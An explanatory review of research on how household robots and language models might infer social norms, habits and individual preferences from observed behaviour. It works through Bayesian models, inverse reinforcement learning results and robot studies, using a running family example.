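The correction is probably the best single sign, because Ana herself rejects what she has just done. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and changes course when he realises his mistake. According to Wood and Rünger, people seem to make slips like this about six times a week, so the robot may not have to wait long to see one. If the bench has been moved and Ana starts to put her bag down where it used to be, that can be an equally clear sign.

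When the robot moves the keys itself, it should tell Ana where they are. Otherwise, it will learn only that she couldn't find them. If she carries them back to the stove, she probably wants them there. Her silence is weaker evidence, since it shows only that she didn't mind enough to say anything.

People use some of these signs too. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) told participants about a man whose new office door would jam if he turned the knob anticlockwise, as he did at home. On a scale where 100 meant he would definitely turn it clockwise, their predictions averaged 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated. But people can also overlook habit. In another experiment, after watching someone take the same route eight times, 86% of participants still predicted that the person would use a new shortcut. A robot that learned from human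 judgments might therefore mistake many habits for plans.

Asking Ana why she leaves her keys on the stove may not help, because people are poor judges of their own habits. Miller, in *Wake up and smell the habit*, describes a study by Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood in which coffee drinkers said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. When the researchers tracked them for a week, the two were equally influential. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, the study itself, found that people made this mistake even with an incentive to be accurate. Wood and Rünger add that people with stronger habits are more certain of their intentions, although those intentions predict their behaviour less well. So Ana might confidently answer "So I can find them", having inferred this from her own behaviour, just as the robot might. The robot would do better to ask about the outcome,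 because she can answer this without knowing what causes her habit: "Would you like me to hang your keys on the hook?"

### Habits that people want to keep

Many habits are also things people want, because most habits began that way. Ana first chose to use the stove as a shelf when it was broken and convenient, and repetition made the choice automatic. There may be no clear point at which the preference ended and the habit began. *Bad habits–good goals?* places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control. The robot should therefore estimate separately how strongly the cue triggers the action and how much Ana wants the outcome. Both may be high, as when she locks the front door at night without thinking and would be upset to find it unlocked.

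People can also value a routine for its own sake. Wood and Rünger cite evidence that students who keep choosing the same seat in a classroom feel more comfortable, confident and in control, even if they first picked it at random. Ben may have started turning the radio off at nine when Caro was small and needed to sleep. She is a teenager now, so that reason is gone, but he may have come to like ending the evening that way. If Dev turns the radio back on and Ben gets up to switch it off again, the robot has good evidence that Ben wants it off. It still doesn't know whether he wants the silence or enjoys the ritual of turning the knob himself. If he enjoys the ritual, a robot that switches the radio off for him at nine would take that away.

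## How can a model weigh all the evidence together?

The robot may have seen people go barefoot for a month, watched Ben react to Dev, heard Ana say "we" and found signs that some of what it sees is habit. It can't just count the observations that point to a norm, because some are far more informative than others and several may share a cause. It needs a model that gives the probability of each observation under each explanation.

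### An actor, a judge and a norm

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, built a small model of this kind to describe how people infer norms. An actor can follow a possible norm or break it, and a judge who sees a breach can object or say nothing. In the hallway, Dev is the actor and Ben is the judge. The model has five yes-or-no variables:

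- N: the norm exists
- D₁: the actor wants to do the action in question
- A₁: the actor does it
- D₂: the judge wants the result
- A₂: the judge steps in after a breach

The model includes D₂, Ben's own wishes, since he might object to Dev's shoes only because he dislikes mud. The norm is the one cause that influences both people, so the robot can combine evidence about it from everyone it watches, but it can learn little about Ben's wishes from Dev's.

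Tan and Ong compared three versions of the model, which differ in how a norm influences people. In the joint-effect version, norms and desires are independent, and both influence what people do. In the desire-mediation version, a norm changes behaviour only by changing what people want. In the fully connected version, people may come to want what the norm requires, and the norm also influences their behaviour directly.

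The three versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Ana takes off her shoes, and the robot then learns whether she likes doing so. It starts with an even chance that there is a norm. In the joint-effect and fully connected versions, she takes her shoes off with probability 0.95 if there is a norm and she wants to, 0.8 if there is a norm but she doesn't want to, 0.9 if she merely wants to, and 0.1 if neither applies. In the desire-mediation version, only her wish counts, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Where norms can shape desires, she wants her shoes off with probability 0.7 under a norm and 0.3 without one. In the joint-effect version this probability is always 0.5. With these invented numbers, the probability of a norm becomes:

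| Version | Ana takes off her shoes | She also likes doing so | She would rather keep them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Desire mediation | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fully connected | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the joint-effect version, Ana's liking for bare feet is enough to explain what she does, so the norm becomes less probable. Statisticians call this "explaining away". People seem to reason like this about relationships too. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), observers used whether two people shared something to judge how close they were, and the same act changed their judgments by different amounts depending on what else could explain it.

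In the desire-mediation version, once the robot knows what Ana wants, seeing her take off her shoes adds no evidence of a norm. Her reluctance suggests that no norm has shaped her wishes, so the robot has to treat the action as a slip. That would misinterpret Caro, who takes off her shoes because her parents expect it and may resent doing so. The fully connected version suits a household better because it covers both Caro and someone like Ben, who has come to enjoy what the rule requires. However, knowing what Ana likes hardly changes the probability of a norm in this version, since a norm could have produced her liking, or her liking could explain the action without one.

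### What 200 people inferred

Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 US adults, who each read two stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table instead of taking it to the return station. Casey, whom Bailey hasn't noticed, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

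For each story, some participants estimated how likely the norm and the desires were, and others estimated how likely people were to act given a norm, a desire or both. Tan and Ong used these estimates to calculate the predictions of each version of the model. They then compared the predictions with the judgments of about 50 participants per story who inferred the norm and the desires from the actions. These participants considered a norm less likely after someone broke it, and more likely again if the judge objected.

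The estimates themselves favoured the fully connected version. Participants thought people were more likely to want to return their trays if there was a norm, which contradicts the joint-effect version. They also expected a norm to change what people did even when their desires stayed the same, which contradicts desire mediation. The correlations with the inferred norms and desires were less clear:

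| Model | Tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray story, a desire-only model, which contains no norm, matched people's judgments as well as the fully connected model did, and the two simpler versions matched them better than either. The evidence for including a norm therefore comes from the littering story, where the desire-only model did clearly worse. Averaged over both stories, the fully connected model scored only slightly higher than the joint-effect version (0.939 versus 0.931).

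Tan and Ong suggest that the littering story separated the models better because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want. They also report that many participants were sure of the norms before seeing anyone act, and that participants differed widely in how much influence they gave to norms. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model's inferences match people's, and people can be wrong about whether a norm exists. A robot can use the model's structure, but it needs its own evidence to set the model's numerical values.

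### The shoe rule, step by step

The shoe example also needs an explanation based on custom, which Tan and Ong's model leaves out. A muddy path affects everyone who walks up it, just as a norm would, so a model with only a norm and separate desires could mistake a custom for a norm. The calculation below therefore compares a norm, a custom and independent tastes. All its numbers are invented, and those for the residents come from the earlier comparison of their choices.

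At each step, the robot multiplies the probability of each explanation by the probability of the new observation under that explanation. It then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows rounded figures, but the calculation uses the unrounded ones.

| | Norm | Custom | Independent tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
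| Chance that all three residents take off their shoes | 0.729 | 0.512 | 0.064 | |
| Product | 0.219 | 0.154 | 0.026 | 0.398 |
| **Probability after watching the residents** | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Chance that Ben asks Dev to take his off | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Product | 0.330 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.381 |
| **Probability after Ben's request** | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1 |

If Ben had seen Dev's shoes and said nothing, the robot would instead have used the chances of silence, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The norm's probability would then have fallen to about 0.36, and the custom would have become the most probable explanation at 0.56.

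That 0.36 combines the probability of a norm that covers only the residents with the probability of one that also covers Dev. The 0.6 chance of a request could arise if two thirds of such norms cover guests, Ben enforces those nine times out of ten, and he never asks a guest to follow a rule for residents only. Under these assumptions, after Ben's silence, the probability is 0.30 that a norm covers only the residents and 0.06 that one covers Dev. The robot should still expect Ana to correct Caro, but it has almost no reason to say anything to Dev.

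The robot can add what people say as evidence in the same way. Suppose Ana later says "we take our shoes off here", and she is as likely to say "we" about a custom as about a norm. With the earlier rates for how she talks, her remark raises the probability of a norm only from 0.86 after Ben's request to 0.87. The robot must also avoid counting one event twice. If Ben says "we don't wear shoes in here" as he asks Dev to take his off, the request and the "we" come from the same decision to speak, so the robot should estimate the probability of the whole sentence. The robot could also include habit as another explanation for the residents' behaviour, with its own column.

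The next table changes one assumption at a time, to show how much the result depends on each.

| Changed assumption | Norm after Ben's request | Norm after Ben's silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Under a norm, Ben asks guests with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Under a custom, Ben asks with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The residents' tastes are often alike (0.232 instead of 0.064) | 0.79 | 0.29 |
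| The priors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Dev's choice to keep his shoes on also counts | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The prior makes the largest difference after a request and a large difference after silence, so a robot that starts with firm assumptions about shoes will need several observations to overcome them. After a request, the robot most needs to know how often Ben would ask even if there were no norm, for example because the tiles are slippery, while after silence it most needs to know how often he would ask if there were a norm. Judging by the CBS News poll, the figure of 0.6 may well be too high for American homes.

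The last row uses the earlier probabilities that Dev would keep his shoes on. The main calculation leaves them out because he may only have come to return a drill. If those probabilities do apply, the norm remains the most probable explanation even after Ben's silence. But in Tan and Ong's stories, a breach made the norm less probable. Their participants could assume that Bailey and Avery knew the local rules, whereas Dev has only just arrived.

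### From one action to a long sequence

A household robot sees thousands of actions, not just one breach and one reaction, and has many possible rules to consider. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends the approach to this setting. In a Markov game, several agents act step by step in a shared world, each for its own rewards. The paper adds norms, which classify an agent's actions so far as compliance or violation. A prohibition rules out certain effects at all times. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "if the river is more than 30% polluted, clean it within 20 steps".

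The learner keeps a probability for each candidate norm ν and updates it after every action a that it sees in a situation s:

P_new(ν) ∝ π(a | s, ν) × P_old(ν), where π(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Here π is the probability of the action if the norm holds, and Q^ν is the action's long-run value to the agent, including the penalty for breaking the norm. The exponential is the same as in the preference learner that misread Ana's keys, but this learner treats people's rewards as known and infers the norms.

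Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben comes home with his arms full of shopping. Taking off his shoes requires 1 unit of effort, and breaking a norm would be as bad for him as 3 units. Without a norm, keeping them on is better by 1, so he takes them off with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With a norm, taking them off is better by 2, and the probability is 0.88. If he takes them off, the likelihood ratio is 3.3 in favour of a norm. On another day his shoes are soaked, and taking them off is better by 2 even without a norm and by 5 with one. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.99, and the ratio is only 1.1, so the robot learns most from people who comply when it is inconvenient.

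Oldenburg and Tan simulated agents that picked apples and kept a river clean. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and a newcomer had to find these among 68 candidates by watching. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions. One exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to do this and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the norm, and after 300 steps it gave the norm an average probability of only 0.4. A robot could similarly conclude that Caro has no ten o'clock bedtime if Caro keeps missing it because practice ends late.

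The newcomer was also much too ready to infer norms. By the end it had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms it had accepted by the end were real. One cause was what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The agents cleaned the river so regularly that nobody ever had to move around while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then. A household robot might similarly infer a ban on high heels in the hall because nobody in the family owns any.

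Another cause was a shortcut in the calculation. Considering every combination of 68 norms would have taken too long, so the learner updated the probability of each norm as if it were the only one. As a result, when one norm already explained an action, the action still made overlapping norms more probable. If Ben takes off his shoes, "no shoes on the carpet", "no shoes in the hall" and "no shoes after dark" all become more probable, although any one of them would explain what he did.

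### When a shared taste looks like a norm

The learner also assumes that everyone knows and follows one shared set of norms. This makes learning much faster, because the learner doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about the rules. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the assumption may be inaccurate, since other agents can also be uncertain about the norms. In a home, it can lead the robot to mistake a coincidence of tastes for a norm, particularly if the robot is wrong about what people like.

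Suppose there is no shoe rule, and Ana, Ben and Caro all love walking in socks. The robot doesn't know this and assumes that taking off their shoes is a small nuisance to each of them, as it was to Ben with his shopping. Each removal then has a ratio of 3.3, so three removals multiply the odds of a norm by 35 and raise its probability from a prior of 0.3 to 0.94. The robot might then tell Dev about a rule that doesn't exist. If the robot had known that they love walking in socks, the ratio would have been 1.1 each time, and the probability would have reached only 0.38.

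The robot's own behaviour can make the error worse. In another of Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, three agents started with no established norms and tried some out while watching each other. They came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose. If the robot puts out slippers because it suspects a no-shoes norm, and people take off their shoes more often because the slippers are there, the robot shouldn't count the extra removals as evidence of the norm.

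### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Better information about people's tastes would prevent that error, but a robot that has to infer both tastes and norms from the same behaviour may be unable to tell them apart. If every action it could see is as likely under a norm as under a shared taste, watching for longer doesn't change the odds between them, as with the month of bare feet. Statisticians say that a cause is not identifiable when a different cause would produce exactly the same distribution of observations.

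Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that shows how this can happen. Let r be what someone gains from each action, and Ψ the cost that a rule limits, such as the mud that shoes bring in. Under certain mathematical conditions, the best behaviour within the limit is also the best behaviour for someone who has no limit but whose reward is

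r − Ψξ*

where ξ* is a suitable price on the cost. A Ben who loves his shoes but obeys a rule can therefore act exactly like a Ben who obeys no rule and dislikes mud by the right amount. No recording of his arrivals would tell them apart as long as the circumstances stayed the same. Many methods for inferring constraints avoid the problem by assuming that the rewards are already known, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. A household robot can't assume this, because the family's tastes are part of what it has to learn.

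It is also hard to tell whether people act alike because one influences the other or because they were already similar. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use a parent's question to illustrate the problem: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" A boy might say yes because Joey inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because the bridge is collapsing and jumping is safer. Shalizi and Thomas show that influence and similarity generally can't be separated by observation alone when an unmeasured trait both brought people together and affects what they do. For example, Ana and Ben may have moved in together partly because both like a tidy home. If both take off their shoes at the door, Ben may be following Ana's example or acting on a taste they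 already shared, and knowing who did it first wouldn't show which.

### Which observations break the tie

The proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applies to one set of circumstances, and they warn that the modified reward may fail to predict behaviour when the circumstances or the constraints change. The robot can use such changes to tell a rule from a preference. Suppose Ana announces that shoes are fine this week because the builders have left dust everywhere. Ben may keep his on if he was obeying a rule, but if he dislikes mud, he will still take them off when they are dirty. A freezing floor also helps, because it makes bare feet unpleasant without changing what people demand.

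The robot can also watch the same person in different company. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that care about their own rewards and, to some degree, other people's. Someone who washes up may enjoy it or may be doing it for a flatmate. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can infer both motives from behaviour if each agent acts in two groups that are different enough. They assumed that agents know each other's rewards and care equally about everyone.

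They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The method estimated the chefs' own rewards and their concern for others, with errors scaled so that random guessing scores 1. With recordings of all three pairings, the errors were 0.016 for the chefs' own rewards and 0.008 for their concern for others. With recordings of only one pairing, they were 0.225 and 0.076. Both versions had the same number of recordings, so the improvement came from the variety of pairings. The household robot gets similar variety whenever Ana, Ben or Caro is out.

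What Caro does when she is home alone may be even more useful evidence. Suppose she would keep her shoes on with probability 0.1 if she likes bare feet and 0.5 if she only follows a norm. If she keeps them on one afternoon, that favours the norm by 5 to 1. If she takes them off, that favours her own taste by only 1.8 to 1, partly because she might also do so out of habit. Caro may also think that the robot is watching and might tell her parents, in which case she may act as if they were home.

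How Caro behaves in an empty house shows whether other people affect what she does, but not whether she is responding to a household norm, her mother's temper or her parents' example. To find that out, the robot needs to see how people react when someone breaks the pattern, or to ask. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews ways of distinguishing individual from societal norms, including methods based on frequency and methods based on sanctions. Only the sanction-based methods would help here.

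### Learning shared limits and separate tastes

Differences between people can help too. If Ana likes slippers, Ben likes thick boots and Caro likes trainers, yet none of them wears shoes indoors, their tastes alone are unlikely to explain it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, used this idea to learn shared constraints and individual preferences together. Their test was a simulated grid with two kinds of walker, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks. Neither may step on water. The method receives 20 paths in random order, without labels, and repeats three steps:

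1. It estimates which kind of walker probably made each path.
2. It adjusts each kind's preferences to fit those paths.
3. It considers the tiles that nobody has visited, and marks one as forbidden if doing so makes the observed paths sufficiently more probable.

Marking a tile as forbidden can make the observed paths more probable because it removes routes that the walkers could have taken but didn't. The rock-lover's paths show that rocks are allowed, even though the grass-lover avoids them. In Shah and colleagues' example, the method found the water but also marked some ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tendency to forbid everything people didn't do, and reduces it by using demonstrations of many different tasks. A robot that sees the family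 only on weekday evenings will therefore probably infer too many rules.

Shah and colleagues report an error of 0.027 in identifying the forbidden tiles, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same goals. However, when they set their own method to assume a single kind of walker, its error rose only from 0.023 to 0.027. Recognising different tastes therefore seems to explain little of the method's advantage, at least in such a simple world.

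The method has two larger problems in a home. A designer has to choose the number of kinds of people in advance, and a constraint has to be absolute, so the method can't mark a tile as forbidden if anyone visits it even once. Ben's three steps across the carpet to fetch his keys would permanently rule out the shoe norm. How readily the method marks a tile also depends on a threshold that the designer sets. If the threshold is too low, the method treats places that people merely dislike as forbidden, which confuses preferences with norms.

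### Leaving the weighing to a language model

Instead of using formulas, a designer could try giving the robot's observations to a large language model. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models infer unfamiliar norms. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where everyone follows an arbitrary hidden rule and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to run errands without any violations. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven language models tested, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule.

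The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but the model gave up the belief only after it received a penalty itself. Every violation in this world brings a visible penalty, so a Bayesian learner that knew this would have rejected the belief the first time an agent broke the supposed rule without penalty. A household robot with the same weakness would learn a family's rules mainly by breaking them, which would annoy the family.

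Research on whether language models confuse norms with other people's quirks has given mixed results. When all the other agents also showed an unrelated behaviour that nobody penalised, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the rule, though the test covered only eight norms that the model had already mastered. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more confusion. In that study, a newcomer joined a group of language models discussing exam questions. The group shared its reasoning with the newcomer only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Some members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the rule, and versions designed to attend to sanctions still copied them, though less. When the quirks were burdensome, such as writing a sonnet before each answer within a 200-word limit, the newcomer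 followed the rule less often and gave fewer correct answers.

This may be because the red cross shows at once who has broken the rule, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomer received only the words "No response", which didn't explain what was wrong with its message. Reactions in a family are often closer to the second case. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should work out whether a sanction would still have followed without a particular behaviour. If Ben frowns when Dev walks in wearing shoes, talking loudly on the phone and dripping from the rain, the robot can't tell which of the three bothered him. It would learn more from Ben's reaction on a dry day when Dev comes in quietly with his shoes on.

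## What have robots managed so far?

Most robots that learn rules from people have learned what the robot itself may do. This is easier than learning what people expect of one another, because people correct the robot's mistakes at once. Ana tells the robot to stop when it reaches for her mug, but when Dev walks in with his shoes on, the robot has done nothing wrong and nobody is talking to it. Researchers have made progress on the easier problem since 2018, but more recent systems for the home mostly learn one person's wishes or receive the household's rules in writing.

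### One reprimand, three lessons

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught Baxter, a robot with two arms, whose things it could touch. Their system stores what it knows in three forms:

- general rules that forbid an action under certain conditions, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that the robot may not throw away anything that belongs to anyone
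- permissions and prohibitions for single objects
- the probability that each person owns each object

The ownership probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids. If it is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, the rule against throwing away owned objects applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot won't throw the wallet away if that value is above a threshold the user sets.

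In a demonstration, a user asked a Baxter robot to clear the workspace. When it tried to throw away a red object, the user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The system treated this as a prohibition on throwing away that object, a claim to own it, and a norm about that user's belongings. It then correctly predicted that the other red objects belonged to the same person and left them alone.

Baxter can also work out a general rule from examples. The system revises its rules whenever someone gives it new information:

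1. If someone forbids an action that no current rule covers, the system starts with the broadest rule, "never do this". It then adds conditions so that the rule still covers the forbidden case but as few permitted ones as possible.
2. If someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the system looks for an exception that covers the permitted case but few forbidden ones, and subtracts it from the rule.
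3. If someone states a rule outright, the system narrows it when earlier examples contradict it, but doesn't widen it. "Don't touch my stuff" may come to mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but not "don't touch anyone's stuff".

This gives the robot a way to learn how widely a rule applies. If Ana tells it not to pick up her things, it learns a rule about Ana's things. If Ben and Caro then stop it from picking up theirs, but it is allowed to pick up things that nobody owns, the robot can replace the rule about Ana's things with one about everyone's belongings.

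The system can also use a known rule to infer who owns something. Suppose the robot may not throw away anything that has an owner, and it finds a pair of old trainers in the hall. In this invented example, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to Ana owning them and 0.2 to Ben owning them, and rules out everyone else. If these two possibilities are independent, the chance that the trainers have an owner is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. When somebody tells the robot not to throw them away, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are Ana's to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68, and the probability that they are Ben's to about 0.45.

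But an unexpected prohibition might also mean that the robot's rules are incomplete. Ideally, the system would infer the rules and the owners together, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to decide in advance how probable each rule was. Instead, the system looks for new rules only when more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions it has received conflict with its current ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what. A household robot has the same problem when it has to infer both tastes and norms from what people do.

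Tan and colleagues tested the rule learner in a simulation with 20 blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn that it wasn't allowed to throw away anyone's blocks, pick up the second agent's blocks or collect red ones. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted what the robot was allowed to do.

| | Told about every block | Told about half | Told about a quarter |
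|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knows who owns what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Robot is unsure who owns what | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed it was allowed to do anything would have been right 58.3% of the time. With less information, the robot often learned rules that meant something quite different from the true ones, because many rules can fit a few examples. If it has only seen Ana's red blocks, for instance, it can't tell a rule about red blocks from a rule about Ana's blocks.

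The robot also learned while working. In one task, it had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and it was corrected after each error. It made about 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was permitted. When it had to collect the blocks instead, it again averaged about 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75.

In the hallway, this system could learn to leave Ana's shoes where they are, and perhaps never to throw away anyone's. It couldn't learn that Dev should take his off, because it learns only norms for its own actions, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't measure how much anyone would mind if a norm were broken. The 0.75 for the wallet is the robot's confidence that the rule applies.

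The system also does too little to check who is entitled to claim an object. In another demonstration, a second person told Baxter to throw away something it had classed as belonging to the first user. Baxter refused and apologised. The second person then claimed to be the only owner and repeated the command, and Baxter threw the object away.

### Asking in each new place

A robot can also ask what it may do before it makes a mistake. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. Pepper first guessed from its camera what kind of place it was in. Five of the places were of a kind it had already learned, and it recognised four of them. It also correctly treated four of the other five as new kinds of place. At each place it then asked up to three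 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could talk loudly, watch or walk around. The questions took about ten seconds altogether. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because they expected more questions to annoy people.

Pepper stores each permission as an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end shows how strongly the evidence supports the permission, and the upper end shows how plausible the permission remains given the evidence. If the first answer is yes, the interval is [1, 1], and if it is no, the interval is [0, 0]. The answer to whether Pepper could talk quietly was no in the first library and yes in the second, which widened the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

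The published intervals imply that Pepper asked thirty questions, six of which it had already asked in another place of the same kind. The second answer contradicted the first all six times, even though the same experimenter gave every answer. Pepper therefore couldn't tell what it was allowed to do in a place just from knowing what kind of place it was. A robot that has learned the rules of one family's hallway should be careful about applying them in another.

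The intervals also leave out information that a household robot would need. In the kitchens, one yes and one no about talking quietly gave [0.5, 1] rather than [0, 0.5], presumably because the yes came first. If Ana and Ben disagreed about whether the robot could roll across the carpet, the result might depend on which one it asked first. An interval also can't show whether two people disagree or one person has changed their mind. Storing "Ana objects, Ben doesn't" would be better, because the robot could then adapt its behaviour to whoever is at home.

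A clear no, like Ana's request about the knives, doesn't show whether the demand applies to anyone else. That would matter only if Pepper had to tell Dev to stay off the carpet too, but Ayub and Wagner had it ask only about its own actions. They left it to future work to have Pepper use the answers in choosing what to do.

### Starting from a survey

Malle and colleagues propose giving a robot some norms before it arrives. Researchers would survey the community where the robot will work and use the results to build a Starting Norm Base, which lists the actions that each context requires, permits or forbids, and how strongly. People from that community would then correct it.

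The proposal is based partly on the study with pictures of libraries, beaches and other places, in which some participants listed prohibitions instead of prescriptions. Participants had a minute for each picture and produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms on average, depending on the scene. On average, 77% of participants named the most popular prescription for a scene, but that share fell quickly for lower-ranked prescriptions.

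That probably underestimates how far people agree, since someone can know a norm without thinking of it within a minute. In a second study, 100 people saw a scene and a series of actions, and judged whether each action was prescribed or prohibited there. They almost unanimously accepted the prescriptions that the first group had named for the scene, and rejected prescriptions from other scenes about half the time. They distinguished less clearly between prohibitions from the same scene and those from other scenes. Prohibitions also apply in more than one scene far more often than prescriptions do. In the first study, only 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions belonged to a single scene.

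A survey like this can give a robot a prior probability for a home, but not the household's own rules. People largely agree about libraries because libraries have similar rules, whereas two homes on the same street may have opposite ones. Judging by the CBS News poll, a robot in the United States could start with a probability of roughly 0.2 that a host will ask Dev to take his shoes off. A larger survey would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether Ana is one of those hosts. Some rules would never appear in a survey, such as a family's rule that the chair by the window stays where it is because the cat sleeps there.

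Malle and colleagues suggest correcting the norms through a Norm Learning Game, in which the robot describes what it plans to do in an imagined situation and people comment. This is safer than letting a robot learn from real breaches, and it helps with prohibitions, which are hard to learn by watching people who rarely break them. If Ana, Ben and Caro played the game, the robot could learn their own rules.

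However, a player in the game can only tell the robot that it has misunderstood the situation, missed a norm or given a norm the wrong force. Ana has no way to say "that's just me", so the robot might add her tastes to its list of norms. The game would need a fourth correction that changes whom a norm covers. The proposal was also untested as a whole when Malle and colleagues published it.

### Learning one person at a time

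If a device has only one user, the difference between a norm and a preference hardly matters, because the device can do what that person wants. Several systems avoid the problem by serving only one user.

Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, predict what someone would allow a smart speaker to share. They wanted to avoid asking constantly, because people who face too many privacy questions tend to accept everything without thinking. Their method represents each preference as a number from −1 for total disapproval to 1 for total approval, and fills in the missing ones in three steps:

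1. It compares the user with others by adding up the differences between their answers to questions that both have answered.
2. It averages the most similar people's answers to the question that the user hasn't answered.
3. It turns a sufficiently low average into a prohibition and a sufficiently high one into a permission. Anything in between produces no norm.

They tested the predictions on a survey in which 1,737 people had rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable it was to share various kinds of data. The predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for a method that predicted the average answer for everyone and 1.61 for random guesses. For the 100 people whose own answers varied most, the average error was only 0.75. In a separate study, 47 people rated the resulting norms as more appropriate than randomly generated ones. The improvement was about a quarter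 of the gap between the random norms' rating and a perfect one.

Serramia and colleagues use "norm" for any instruction that permits or prohibits something, even if it only expresses one user's preference. Suppose the method used thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, and its predictions of how people feel about shoes indoors were −0.7 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben and 0.6 for Caro. It would create a prohibition for Ana, nothing for Ben and a permission for Caro. These wouldn't conflict if each person had their own device, as Serramia and colleagues assume. But a robot in a shared hallway would have both a prohibition and a permission, and no way to tell which applied to Dev.

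*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) describes TAACo, a system that learns how much help a person wants with household tasks. For each task, it predicts whether the robot should act now, act later, remind the user or do nothing. Patel and Chernova interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 tasks each. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so Patel and Chernova trained a separate model for each person. After feedback on 40 tasks, TAACo predicted 71% of a person's answers correctly, compared with 46% for a system that stored explicit rules and applied them to new tasks.

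TAACo learns from people's reasons as well as their choices. It first rates each task on general concepts, such as how noisy or dangerous it is, and then learns which concepts matter to the user. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 64% when Patel and Chernova removed the part of the training that used people's explanations. This supports the idea that a household robot can learn more from a demand if it also learns the reason for it.

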